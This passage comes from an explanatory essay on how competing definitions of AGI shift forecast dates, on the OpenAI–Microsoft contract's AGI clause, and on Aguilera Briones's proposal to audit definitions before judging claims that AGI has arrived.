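The dates mostly get later as the standard rises from the typical person to every worker, but definitions can't explain all of the differences. Amodei's date is the earliest he thought possible, OpenAI's is a target, and the others are dates by which forecasters saw a 50% chance of reaching the standard. The dates also come from different people at different times. Isolating the effect of the definition would require asking the same people about several definitions at once.

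To see how large that effect could be, suppose everyone agrees that AI can do 40% of cognitive tasks today and that the share it can't do halves every three years. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Share of tasks required for AGI | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| more than 50% | about 1 |
| 90% | about 8 |
| 99% | about 18 |
| 99.9% | about 28 |

In this example, two people can agree completely about the technology, yet one says that AGI is a year away and the other says 28 years, because they define AGI differently. The choice of threshold matters most at the high end of the scale, where going from 99% to 99.9% takes ten years, compared with seven for going from 50% to 90%. Under definitions that allow no exceptions, such as Legg's, the date of AGI therefore depends especially on how quickly AI overcomes its last few weaknesses.

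This also makes old forecasts hard to judge. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* cites Altman's January 2025 statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Unless we know which traditional understanding he meant, we can't say what result would have proved him wrong. Legg's forecast is much easier to check because he has described a test, although people could still disagree about which tasks belong in it.

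### Dropping the term or keeping it

Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to AGI, and Altman and Pachocki have moved towards a more specific goal, an autonomous AI researcher. They said they would define it when the time came instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". A new name alone doesn't solve much. If OpenAI decides in 2028 what counts as an autonomous researcher, it will again be judging its own success by a standard it chose after seeing the results.

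Researchers have stronger reasons for giving up the term. *Unsocial Intelligence* objects to the value choices hidden in it, and Goldfeder and colleagues object to making human generality the aim of research. Both objections would remain if everyone agreed on a definition, because they concern the goal.

The case for keeping the term is that people can use a vague word well while its borderline cases are far away. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region's edges are vague, but a driver leaving Chicago knows to go west and doesn't have to decide whether a town on the outskirts counts until they get close.

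The comparison works well for the early history of AGI. In 2002, readers could tell from the term "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel and his colleagues wanted something broader than a chess program, and a precise threshold would have added little. The comparison is a weaker defence now, because the disagreement over Astra suggests that current systems are among the borderline cases, at least for the less demanding definitions. If so, Irving's comparison implies that people should start specifying exactly what they mean by AGI.

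The term "pre-AGI technologies" in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract was clear enough in 2019, when nobody thought that OpenAI's products were AGI. As AGI began to seem closer and more money depended on the definition, the companies reportedly added a profit threshold, then a panel, and finally replaced the trigger for payments with a date and a limit. Both companies can tell when a date has passed, although it has nothing to do with intelligence.

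Specific measures could also replace the term "artificial general intelligence" in many other uses. A government worried about unemployment could write a law that depends on employment figures, and one worried about cyberattacks could refer to tests of hacking ability. Neither would have to decide whether a system was generally intelligent. The term would still be useful as a loose name for the broader change that such measures are meant to track.

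### Agreeing on a standard before judging a claim

Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for people who can't avoid the term "AGI", such as a regulator that must respond to a claim that AGI has arrived. He uses five criteria to rate how suitable existing definitions are as public standards, and adds an audit of the institutions behind them. He doesn't offer a new definition.

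The procedure has to treat every definition the same way and expose its hidden assumptions. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. The audit then covers who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in the result, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this and who may change the threshold.

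The OpenAI–Microsoft clause does badly on these questions. Two companies with large financial interests wrote the definition and could revise it whenever both agreed. At first, one of them would also have certified the result. The 2025 panel was an improvement because it would have provided an outside check, but the public could not have assessed that check without knowing the panel's members or criteria.

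Aguilera Briones demonstrated the method on the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence up to 2025, the claim was supported under a performance-based definition, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, skill acquisition or an ability profile. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. People who consider AGI an empty term would reject the question of whether current AI qualifies.

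People often combine an easy requirement from one definition with the prestige of a harder one, as in this claim's reference to a well-educated adult. Setting the standard first would prevent this and stop critics from adding requirements after a system has met the existing ones.

The procedure can't show which definition is right, and Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that it can. He regards "intelligence" as a term that both describes and praises, so evidence about what systems can do won't settle the definition by itself. A regulator using his method would still have to choose and defend a standard.

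The method is also untested. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration himself, and he says that independent users still need to try it. If two regulators scored the same definition very differently, they would be arguing about what the scores mean instead of what AGI means.

Aguilera Briones's political argument doesn't depend on the scoring. A state that adopts a company's definition also adopts its threshold, and may leave the company free to change that threshold. He calls the ability to contest, certify and revise such a definition "definitional sovereignty". If a law imposed duties on AGI developers but relied on them to announce that they had built AGI, a company could avoid those duties by never announcing it.
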